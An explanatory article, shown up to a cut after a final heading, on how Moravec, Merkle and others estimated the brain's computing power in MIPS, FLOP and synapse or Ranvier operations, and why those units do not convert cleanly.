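# MIPS, calculations per second and FLOP in early estimates of the brain's computing power

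## What do MIPS, calculations per second and FLOP per second count?

Estimates of the brain's computing power are attempts to work out how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. The best-known early figures, from the 1970s to the 2000s, come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist; and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology. Moravec and Kurzweil used theirs to forecast when affordable machines would match the brain.

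Early estimates of the brain's computing power used different units. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists several in one table, with Moravec's in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), Merkle's in operations per second and Kurzweil's in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, although Kurzweil had written "calculations". Whether these estimates agree depends on what each unit counts and on facts about the brain that were uncertain then and partly remain so.

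### Neurons, synapses and powers of ten

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called nerve impulses or spikes, down a long fibre whose branches end at junctions with other cells, called synapses. An impulse that reaches a synapse usually releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own impulse. The size of a synapse's effect on the voltage is its weight, which changes with learning. A neuron's firing rate is the number of impulses it sends per second.

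The totals are large, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^3 is a thousand, and 10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros, or a hundred trillion. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two estimates three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of a thousand.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates that the brain has roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The average firing rate is less certain. Some neurons can peak above 100 impulses per second, but recordings in living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10. The brain's energy supply also limits the average rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 impulses per second per neuron would use more energy than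 the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1. Several early estimates assumed 100, which alone makes their results two or three orders of magnitude higher.

### Instructions

MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program if a result is zero. Moravec's eventual estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is therefore 10^14 instructions per second.

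Instructions differ in how much work they do. Suppose a processor has to add two 32-bit (binary digit) whole numbers held in memory and put the result back in memory. The 6502, the chip in the Apple II home computer, handles numbers eight bits at a time, so it has to add them in four slices and carry from each slice to the next, which takes 13 instructions. A 32-bit processor with a small, simple instruction set needs four: two fetches, an addition and a store. The VAX, a minicomputer of the late 1970s with hundreds of elaborate instructions, can do this in one. The gap is wider for multiplication, because the 6502 has no multiply instruction and must build each product out of dozens of shifts and additions.

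A machine running at 15 MIPS may do the same work as another running at 30, as Richardson (1987) explained in *MIPS*, a report for NASA. Richardson compared MIPS to the speed of the saw in a sawmill, which is a fair guide to the mill's output only if the mills being compared have similar feeder belts, blades and workers. A joke of the time was that MIPS stood for "meaningless indicator of processor speed". Richardson thought this went too far, since published MIPS ratings tracked test results well among similar machines with similar workloads.

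Some MIPS ratings measure a computer's speed relative to a VAX-11/780 rather than the number of instructions it executes. In the 1980s, computers were commonly rated by how many times faster than the VAX they ran a given program, with the VAX assumed to be a 1-MIPS machine. According to *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to David Patterson and John Hennessy's textbook on computer design, people believed this for four years, until Joel Emer of DEC, the manufacturer, measured the VAX and found that it ran at 0.5 MIPS. Later VAXes that executed three million instructions per second were therefore called 6-MIPS computers.

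The economist William Nordhaus tried to account for differences between machines with a unit called the "standardized operation". Under his formula, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, a machine's score rises with its word length and memory and falls with the time it takes to add and to multiply. One standardized operation equals about twenty 32-bit additions.

### FLOP, "calculations" and "ops"

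A floating-point number consists of some significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so the same format can hold both 0.0003 and six billion. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Older texts use FLOPS for this rate, and MFLOPS or megaflops for a million per second.

Definitions of a floating-point operation differ in which arithmetic they include. *MFLOPS as a Performance Metric*, from the same textbook supplement, counts additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. According to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its list of the world's 500 fastest computers counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers. The list ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark in which each machine solves a large system of linear equations. Speed is the number of operations divided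 by the time taken.

A clear advantage of counting FLOP rather than instructions is that the count depends less on the computer. A program that multiplies a million pairs of floating-point numbers performs a million multiplications on any computer, however many instructions each one takes. This is only roughly true, because machines differ in which operations are basic. The Cray-2 supercomputer had no divide instruction and needed several floating-point operations for one division, while Motorola's 68882 chip could compute a sine in a single operation. FLOP counts also leave out every other kind of work. A compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions, does hardly any floating-point arithmetic, so it runs at close to zero FLOP/s even on the fastest machine in the world.

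"Calculation" and "op" have no standard definition. When Intel announced its i860 processor in 1989, it advertised 100 million floating-point operations per second and 150 million "operations" per second. The second figure added one whole-number operation per clock tick to the first. Both were peak rates, which a chip reaches only under ideal conditions. On the SPEC benchmarks, a set of ordinary programs, a rival with peak ratings of 16 and 33 million was about 15% faster than the first i860 systems.

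Writers on the brain have used these terms even more loosely. Some count synapse operations, treating the arrival of one nerve impulse at one synapse as one operation. Kurzweil uses calculations per second (cps), but what he counts as a calculation changes from one estimate to the next.

### The cost of one weighted input

A simple program that simulates a neuron keeps a running sum of the neuron's inputs. For each input, it multiplies the input's strength by the weight of the synapse and adds the product to the sum. This counts as two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, but the number of instructions depends on the processor.

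Intel's 8086, from 1978, had no floating-point hardware. For each floating-point operation, a program had to separate the numbers into digits and exponents, do the arithmetic, round the result and put it back into floating-point form. Intel's timings, reproduced by PCjs Machines, give 1,600 microseconds each for a multiplication and an addition on a chip with a 5 MHz clock. At that speed, an 8086 executed about a third of a million instructions per second, so the multiplication and addition for the weighted input took roughly 1,000 instructions.

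Adding Intel's 8087, a companion chip for floating-point arithmetic, cut the two times to 19 and 17 microseconds. The job now takes four instructions: fetch the weight, multiply it by the input, add the running sum, and store the result. The arithmetic runs about ninety times faster, but the MIPS figure drops from 0.33 to at most 0.11, because the four instructions take at least 36 microseconds. Floating-point hardware is the standard example of this effect, and Kelly (1997) uses it in *millions of instructions per second* to show students that performance can improve while the MIPS figure falls.

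Later processors have instructions that work on several numbers at once. These "packed" instructions take no longer than ordinary ones, according to *SIMD*, a set of teaching notes named after the technique (single instruction, multiple data). If the processor handles eight numbers at a time, the same four instructions can deliver one weighted input to each of eight neurons, for a total of 16 FLOP. A program with only one input can still use them, but it discards seven of the eight results.

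A programmer can also do the job without any FLOP by storing the weights and inputs as whole numbers. Even the 8086 on its own then needs only about four instructions.

| Processor | Weighted inputs | Instructions | FLOP | FLOP per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8086, whole numbers | 1 | about 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8086, floating point in software | 1 | about 1,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 8086 with 8087 | 1 | about 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
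| Eight numbers per instruction | 8 | about 4 | 16 | 4 |

Excluding the whole-number case, FLOP per instruction varies 2,000-fold in this table for the same piece of work. The definitions of MIPS and FLOP/s therefore don't determine a conversion rate between them. The ratio has to be measured on real machines, where Sandberg and Bostrom found that it varied by at least two orders of magnitude.

Even the count of two FLOP is open to argument when the program models a real synapse. An impulse either arrives or does not, so the input is always one or zero, and the program only has to add the weight, without multiplying. Carlsmith therefore takes one FLOP per synapse operation as the simplest assumption. The estimates of synaptic precision that Carlsmith collects range from a fraction of a bit to about seven bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with the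 64 bits of a Linpack FLOP.

### Two methods and two questions

Researchers have estimated the brain's computing power in two ways, for which Carlsmith has useful names that came from Dario Amodei, then an adviser on the project. The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job people understand well enough to program. Researchers work out how much computing a program needs to do that job, then multiply by a scaling factor to cover the rest of the brain. Moravec did this with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement before signals reach the brain proper. This method can mislead because the program may do only some of what the tissue does, and the retina may be a poor sample of the brain.

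The mechanistic method counts events in brain tissue and assigns each a number of computer operations. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 impulse per second, the brain performs 10^13 to 10^15 synapse operations per second. Counting the events is simple, but the result can depend mostly on how many computer operations each is assigned. One FLOP per event is the low end. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 just for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Merkle and Kurzweil each used both methods.

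One of the two methods estimates what a computer would need to match the brain's performance, while the other estimates how many events of some kind occur in the brain. In Carlsmith's analogy, someone who wants to build a brick bridge can count the bricks in an old one across the same river. That count shows how many bricks are enough, though a cleverer design might use fewer. If the old bridge is steel, the builder can still count its girders, but needs a further argument to convert that count into a number of bricks.

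A count of the brain's synapse operations can be far too low or far too high as an estimate of the operations a computer would need. A simulation that updates 10^15 synapses every millisecond makes 10^18 updates per second, even if each synapse receives only one impulse in that second, which amounts to 10^15 events in the brain. A program that produced the same behaviour by a more efficient method might need far fewer operations than the brain has events.

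## How did Moravec get from the retina to 100 million MIPS?

Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power grew a hundredfold between 1974 and the late 1990s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had estimated about a trillion operations per second (10^12) in 1974, ten trillion (10^13) in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and 100 trillion (10^14), or 100 million MIPS, in the late 1990s. He based the first estimate on a count of switching events in the brain. For the other two, he put the retina's work at a billion instructions per second and scaled that up to the whole brain. The last estimate was ten times higher than the second only because he used a larger scaling factor.

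### Counting switches in the 1970s

Moravec began these estimates as a student at Stanford, where he worked on programs that estimated distance from pairs of camera images. The lab's computer, a PDP-10, ran at about 1 MIPS and was much too slow to run them in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough and the field was short of ideas.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared a brain with a PDP-10 in bits per second. If a system can move to any of N equally likely next states, one step is worth log2 N bits. He divided this by the time the step takes to get what he called "compute power". He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can switch once a millisecond. One step of the whole brain is then worth 40 billion bits, and the brain's compute power is 40 × 10^12 bits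 per second.

Moravec counted the different things the PDP-10 could do in its next microsecond. It had 32 kinds of instruction, 16 registers and 262,144 memory locations, which comes to 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. He reduced this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The brain is equivalent to 1.5 million PDP-10s at 27 million bits per second each, or 4.7 million at 8.5 million. Moravec called the number "about a million". A million machines at 1 MIPS each execute 10^12 instructions per second, which matches the trillion he remembered in 2004.

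If that is where the trillion came from, it counts PDP-10 instructions, each of which stands for between 8 and 40 switching events in the brain, depending on the rounding. The trillion is also an estimate of capacity, and neurons that can switch a thousand times a second seldom do. At the average rates Carlsmith uses, 40 billion neurons would fire only 4 to 40 billion times a second.

The 1976 essay contains a second estimate, based on vision, which is closer to Moravec's later method. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to perform a simple operation on a million-point image, subtracting from each point the average brightness of its surroundings. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images per second. He judged the visual cortex to be thick enough for a thousand such operations in sequence, so human vision performs 10,000 of them per second on million-point images.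 Matching that would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He divided this number by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result down to 100,000 machines.

At 1 MIPS, 160 seconds for a million points is 160 instructions per point, close to the 100 that Moravec later used for the retina. But the number depends heavily on the programming. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) pointed out that programs in interpreted Lisp, a convenient but slow language, would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. If engineers took the machines apart and rewired their components for this one job, he thought the parts of a single PDP-10 might be enough.

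In his reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach that level if people programmed them well enough.

### A billion instructions per second for the retina

By the mid-1980s, Moravec had switched to the retina, because biologists understood its circuits fairly well and robotics researchers had written programs that did similar work. Light-sensitive cells at the back of the retina pass signals to horizontal cells, which average them over large patches, and to bipolar cells, which average them over smaller ones. Amacrine cells combine these averages with a brief memory of earlier ones. The results go to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve.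 Each ganglion cell signals a difference in brightness in one patch of the image, either between neighbouring areas (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion).

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The rest is multiplication:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
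- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the whole brain

Moravec's figure of 100 instructions per detection is low even by his own account. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, wrote "at least" 100, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, wrote that well-coded detections take a few hundred each. At 300 instructions per detection, the retina would need 3,000 MIPS and the brain 300 million, but he kept his estimate for the brain at about 100 million.

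He also used his units loosely. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) gave the *Mind Children* result as ten trillion "arithmetic operations" per second without changing how he derived it, although many instructions do no arithmetic. By 2000 he was treating instructions and calculations as interchangeable.

Starting from the retina's output has the advantage that the estimate doesn't depend on how neurons work internally. This came up in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), a set of readers' comments on the 1998 paper that the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* printed with Moravec's replies. Paul Hughes objected that neurons are more than on/off switches. They contain protein filaments called microtubules, and he argued that if these take part in computation, the estimate for the brain should rise at least a hundredfold. Another commenter, Włodzisław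 Duch, saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything.

Moravec did not need to settle this, because his estimate started from the output of the whole retina and so already included every mechanism inside the cells. This argument works as long as the retina's output consists only of edge and motion detection. Moravec accepted that condition, writing that his approach would hold unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

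### How many retinas make a brain?

In 2004, Moravec wrote that *Mind Children* had extrapolated from the retina to the brain by neuron count, and that he changed to volume in the 1990s. But in *After Life* he wrote that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, and that he chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", which is the geometric mean of the two. Neuron count alone would have given 10^12 instructions per second for the brain, a tenth of the figure he published. So in the 1990s he dropped neuron count from the compromise and kept volume.

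The neuron ratio comes from 100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina. Both numbers were rough. Ralph Merkle, who also scaled up from the retina by neuron count in *Brain limits*, put the ratio anywhere from 100 to 10,000. Most of the retina's 100 million cells also seem to be light detectors, which supply the image but don't detect edges in it. *After Life* gives the retina about 100 million photocells and only tens of millions of horizontal cells. Leaving out the light detectors, on the grounds that the 1,000 MIPS covers only detecting edges and motion, raises the neuron ratio to several thousand.

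The volume ratio of 100,000 is less certain than it looks. In 1998, Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is less than 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is then more than 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, a retina of that thickness would have to be about 5.5 millimetres on a side.

Two years later, he described the retina's edge- and motion-detecting circuitry as a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, which was quite different from his earlier dimensions. The brain is about 40,000 to 50,000 times as large as circuitry of that size, depending on whether the circuitry is square or round. In the same article, Moravec estimated the computing power of nerve tissue at about 50,000 MIPS per gram, which comes to 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain. He described this as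 "almost 100 million" and called the whole step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes a later version that scales by weight. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain weighs 75,000 times as much, so the brain needs, "in round numbers", 100 million MIPS.

| Basis for the scaling factor | Factor | Brain, in millions of MIPS |
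|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | 1,000 | 1 |
| *Mind Children* compromise | 10,000 | 10 |
| Volume, from the 1998 dimensions | at least 30,000 | at least 30 |
| Volume, from the 2000 dimensions | 40,000 to 50,000 | 40 to 50 |
| Weight, in the later version | 75,000 | 75 |
| Volume, as stated in 1998 | 100,000 | 100 |

The estimates based on size differ by at most a factor of about three, a small difference for such a rough calculation. Using neuron count instead of size changes the answer by up to a hundredfold.

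### Neurons or volume?

In the 1998 commentary, Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, questioned both whether the retina is typical of the brain and whether to scale by volume. The retina is highly optimised and has a regular, repeating layout, so it may be a biased sample. It also has to be flat to do its job, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that could do considerably more computing. Sandberg argued that volume is a poor guide because the two tissues differ so much in structure. By neuron count, the brain, with 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina.

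Sandberg then concluded that Moravec's 10^8 MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this is a slip. A smaller scaling factor gives a lower estimate, and multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS. If Sandberg was right about neurons, Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg's separate point about the density of the cortex does raise the estimate, but Sandberg put no number on it.

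In his reply, Moravec did not address the slip but defended the use of volume. He argued that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy, so it should favour whichever option provides more computing. Brain tissue should therefore do as much computing as possible per unit of volume, however many cells it contains. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

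The disagreement is about how much computing one neuron does. Moravec's estimate for the retina is a billion instructions per second, or ten for each of its 100 million neurons. If brain neurons do the same amount, the whole brain needs 1 million MIPS. For his figure of 100 million MIPS to be right, the average brain neuron must do a hundred times as much as the average retinal neuron. Brain neurons are certainly bigger. *NEURO* (Clark 1997), a mailing-list post defending Moravec, puts the density of neurons in the retina at 100 times that of any other part of the brain. If computing depends on the volume of tissue, that density accounts for the whole hundredfold difference.

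A large neuron with thousands of synapses likely does more than a small one with a few dozen, so neuron count alone probably gives too low a figure. Moravec's evolutionary argument explains why evolution would balance large and small neurons within a tissue where both are possible, but it doesn't establish that the difference is a hundredfold. Moravec conceded that the retina and the cortex work under different constraints. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision is so important that evolution may have packed unusually dense computing into it, in which case his brain figure is too high. Or the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, may have evolved better designs, in which case the figure is too low. He agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one.

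Elsewhere, Moravec justified the extrapolation by saying that the brain's other neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. Taken literally, this is an argument for scaling by the number of neurons.

Another problem with scaling by volume is that much of the brain consists of long-distance wiring, which the retina has little of. This was one of the Foresight Institute post's reasons for treating Moravec's figure as an upper bound. The others were that the retina is probably highly optimised for its job and does not learn. The post cut the estimate by a factor of up to ten, to between 10 and 100 trillion operations per second, but that factor was a guess.

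Sandberg also offered an estimate that doesn't use the retina. It starts from about 10^8 cortical columns, where each column is a group of roughly a hundred neurons and represents one unit of thought. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 impulses per second along each link and one instruction per impulse, this gives 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. A single neuron averages far fewer than 100 impulses per second, but that rate is reasonable for a column of a hundred neurons that each fire about once a second.

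Moravec's first estimate, in the 1970s, counted switching events. He later rejected that approach, writing that what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". The same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation, depending on how the parts are arranged.

### A thousand instructions per neuron

Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was probably not enough to simulate a neuron, which can send up to 1,000 precisely timed impulses per second. A program that checked the neuron every millisecond would have one instruction for each check.

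The instruction budget is closer to adequate if the program does nothing until an impulse arrives. Moravec gave the brain 100 trillion synapses, or 1,000 per neuron. At about four instructions per weighted input, a neuron whose synapses each receive one impulse per second needs about 4,000 instructions per second, and one that receives a tenth as many impulses needs about 400. These counts cover only adding up the weighted inputs. The budget leaves little or nothing for modeling how each input fades over time, for learning, or for finding out which synapses an impulse should reach.

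Moravec meant the figure for a different sort of program, a very efficient one that reproduces what each group of about a thousand neurons does together, using 1 MIPS per group. The retina shows how this can work. It has about a hundred neurons for every ganglion cell, and the program calculates the ganglion cell's output directly, without simulating any of them. This takes 100 instructions ten times a second, or 1,000 instructions per second for a hundred neurons, which is as much as the brain estimate allows for a single neuron.

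To write such a program, someone has to know what the group of neurons computes. People had a good idea of this for the retina, but not for most of the brain. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, Moravec described the brain as worth perhaps 100 million MIPS of "efficient computation". The word "efficient" matters because a programmer who had only a wiring diagram of the brain, and so had to simulate it neuron by neuron, could need far more, even if Moravec was right about what an ideal program would require.

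He applied the same rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron to small animals. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, which makes it equal to a 100-MIPS computer, as powerful as those then driving his university's experimental road vehicles. Here he scaled by the number of neurons, although he had derived the rate from the volume of the human brain.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Moravec offered two pieces of supporting evidence for his total. One was the May 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used 256 special-purpose chips to examine 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have had to run at 3.2 million MIPS to match it. Moravec rounded this to 3 million, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He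 thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and concluded that the near-even match supported his estimate.

Moravec obtained the figure of one-thirtieth for Kasparov's efficiency by dividing Deep Blue's MIPS rating by the brain estimate he wanted to test, so it is not a measurement. With the 1988 estimate of 10 million MIPS, the efficiency would have been about one-third, and with 1 billion MIPS about one three-hundredth. Nothing known about chess or the brain makes one-thirtieth more plausible than either of these.

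Moravec's other comparisons show how widely such efficiencies can vary. In the 1998 paper, he put a person's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. A brain capable of 10^14 instructions per second therefore delivers less than one part in 10^14 of its power at arithmetic. Moravec had also written in 1991 that average computers were a million times less capable than people at perception and movement but about equal to them at chess, which would put an ordinary player's efficiency at around one in a million. Kasparov was far better than an ordinary player, and Moravec did say that hardly anyone else could manage one-thirtieth. But if the figure depends so strongly on the player, it tells us little about brains in general.

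The match doesn't establish a lower limit for the brain's computing power either. If the brain were worth only 1 million MIPS, as neuron count suggests, Deep Blue would have had three times the power of Kasparov's entire brain and yet barely won. That would count against the low estimate if the two had been doing the same sort of work, but they weren't. Deep Blue searched an average of fourteen half-moves ahead as fast as possible, and its designers had not tried to make it see patterns or form strategies. Kasparov examined far fewer positions and judged them better. A program with better judgement could also play as well as Deep Blue with fewer instructions, which would reduce the computing power needed to match Kasparov without changing anything about his brain.

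Rating Deep Blue in MIPS is also problematic. Its general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS, and the other 3 million or so is an estimate of the speed a general-purpose computer would need to do the chess chips' work in software. In the 1998 commentary, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, accepted the rating and guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. Less than $6,000 of parts would then turn a desktop computer into a 3-million-MIPS machine for any task its owner chose, and the hardware for human-level AI would already have existed in 1998. Moravec replied that the advantages of special hardware tend to be short-lived. However, Deep Blue's rating reflects how well its chips suited chess, and the same chips might save far fewer instructions on another problem.

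### Memory and speed

Moravec's other supporting argument was that the brain has the same ratio of memory to speed as a typical computer. He observed that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second, or one megabyte per MIPS, which means they take about one second to run through their memory once. He assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Moravec noted that this agrees with his estimate of 100 million MIPS.

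The figure of one byte per synapse was a guess ("lets say one byte's worth"), although Sandberg thought experience with neural models supported it. Clark, writing a year earlier, said Moravec had previously assumed 10 bits and that this was much too high. The estimates Carlsmith later collected are all below a byte, so the brain's memory could be anywhere from somewhat to many times smaller than Moravec supposed.

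The rule for computers is loose as well. Moravec's example is the early Macintosh, which stayed at half a MIPS while its memory grew from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes, so the time needed to run through memory rose from a quarter of a second to eight seconds. Apple sold both the first model, which he described as very fast for its day, and the last, which he described as intolerably slow. If the brain's ratio of memory to speed could fall anywhere in the same range, 100 million megabytes would fit any speed from about 12 million to 400 million MIPS. He also listed machines well outside this range, such as audio processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have many megabytes for each MIPS.

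It is not clear why the rule should apply to brains. Computers follow it because buyers spend their next dollar on speed or memory, whichever would help more, and because people dislike waiting. Moravec suggested that computers have this ratio because they have to interact with people at human speed. That could explain why computers respond about as quickly as people do, but not why a brain should run through its whole memory in about a second.

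The match seems less mysterious in terms of synapses. A brain with 10^14 synapses and 10^14 instructions per second has one instruction per second for each synapse. Counting synapse operations would give the same figure if each synapse received one impulse per second and each impulse took one instruction. Both assumptions are reasonable, so the agreement may be some evidence for Moravec's total. But it comes from counting events in the brain, and he had told Sandberg that this kind of evidence was not very useful.

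## What did Merkle count, and why did he reject both MIPS and megaflops?

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, wrote that neither MIPS nor megaflops seemed quite appropriate for the brain and that "we need something new". He suggested two replacements, the synapse operation and the total distance that all the brain's impulses travel along nerve fibres in a second.

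The article, headed *Brain limits* in its web copy, gives three estimates of the brain's computing power, each in a different unit.

| Unit | Calculation | Brain, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse operations | 10^15 synapses × 10 impulses per second | 10^16 |
| Analog adds | 10^10 for the retina × 100 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Ranvier ops | 10 watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules | 2 × 10^15 |

### Why measure distance?

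Merkle did not explain what was wrong with MIPS and megaflops, but his argument for measuring distance suggests a reason. Both units count steps inside a processor. Merkle thought that moving signals around was becoming the harder problem, because logic gates, the switching circuits that make up a processor, were getting faster, smaller and cheaper. The brain has the same problem. It could not compute if impulses didn't carry information from one synapse to the next, and every millimetre they travel uses energy.

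Computers have since developed much as he expected. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, published decades after *Energy Limits*, puts the energy for adding two 32-bit numbers at about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) and the energy for fetching them from memory at about 64,000 times as much. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* likewise relates the energy used by an impulse in the cortex to the length of its path.

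Supercomputer engineers eventually adopted a unit for communication too, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, it measures how fast a machine can follow the links of a large random network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* puts the brain at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. TEPS counts links regardless of their length, so it is closer to Merkle's synapse operations than to his millimetres.

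### Synapse operations

Merkle's simplest estimate multiplies 10^15 synapses by an average of 10 impulses per second. His synapse count is at the top of the range Carlsmith later used. His firing rate is at least ten times Carlsmith's, though Carlsmith allows that the true average might be nearer 10.

The brain's energy supply makes a rate of 10 impulses per second unlikely. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg estimates that the brain could sustain at most 3.1 impulses per second per neuron, a higher limit than Lennie's 1.8. Even at 3.1, Merkle's 10^15 synapses would perform only about 3 × 10^15 operations per second.

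### Analog adds and the agreement with Moravec

For his second estimate, Merkle scaled up from the retina, as Moravec had. Most ganglion cells compare a small spot with its surroundings, which physiologists call a centre-surround computation. Merkle assumed that this takes about 100 "analog adds", meaning additions of continuously varying signals rather than of digits, and that each cell does it about 100 times a second:

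- 100 analog adds × 100 times per second = 10,000 per second for each ganglion cell
- 10,000 × 1 million fibres in the optic nerve = 10^10 per second for the retina
- 10^10 × 100 to 10,000 = 10^12 to 10^14 per second for the brain

The scaling factor is the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina. Merkle's textbook listed 10^8 neurons for the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 for the brain. With the current figure of roughly 10^11 for the brain, the factor is 1,000 and the result is 10^13.

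Merkle described this range as "in good agreement" with Moravec's estimate of 10^13 instructions per second in *Mind Children*. The totals agree only because two differences cancel. Both men allowed 100 steps per computation, but Merkle assumed 100 computations a second and Moravec 10, so Merkle's figure for the retina is ten times Moravec's. Moravec then multiplied his retina figure by 10,000, while the middle of Merkle's range of factors is 1,000. With Moravec's factor, Merkle would have got 10^14.

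The right rate is debatable. Moravec chose 10 images per second because people can't tell separate frames apart above that speed, but according to Carlsmith, he also acknowledged that people can see flicker up to about 50 flashes per second. Merkle's rate of 100 per second is therefore somewhat high.

All three of Moravec's estimates, from 10^12 to 10^14, fall within this range, but it is so wide that almost any figure he published would have. The units also differ, because many instructions, unlike analog adds, do no arithmetic.

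The two estimates weren't fully independent either, because Merkle and Moravec drew on some of the same expertise. Merkle took both his figures for the centre-surround computation from a private communication with Tom Binford, and he thanked Binford and Moravec for their comments. Moravec had also thanked Binford, among many others, in *Intelligent Machines* (1977), though this doesn't show that his figure of 100 instructions came from Binford.

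### From a nerve fibre to 2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops

Merkle's third estimate divides the brain's power supply, in watts, by the energy of one basic event, in joules. A watt is one joule per second, so the result is the number of events per second.

Merkle counted an event in nerve fibres that have a fatty insulating coat called myelin. The coat has gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, and an impulse jumps from each node to the next. He called each jump a Ranvier op.

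The membrane around a nerve fibre stores electric charge, as a capacitor does in a circuit. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside, which adds the equivalent of another 50 millivolts to the force pushing them in, for a total of 110 millivolts, or 0.11 volts. When an impulse passes, sodium rushes in and discharges the membrane, and the cell must then recharge it. Merkle calculated the energy from the membrane's capacitance, the amount of charge it holds per volt:

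- A small node has 30 square micrometres of membrane. At 1 microfarad per square centimetre, its capacitance is 3 × 10^-13 farads.
- The coated stretch is 500 times as long as the node, but myelin cuts its capacitance per unit of area by a factor of 250. Its capacitance is therefore twice the node's, or 6 × 10^-13 farads.
- Together they have a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11^2, which is about 5 × 10^-15 joules.
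- The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle rounded this down to 10, because much of the energy doesn't go into useful computation, and 10 ÷ (5 × 10^-15) is 2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops per second.

In other words, all the brain's impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second, or two billion kilometres.

### Why the energy figure is an upper bound

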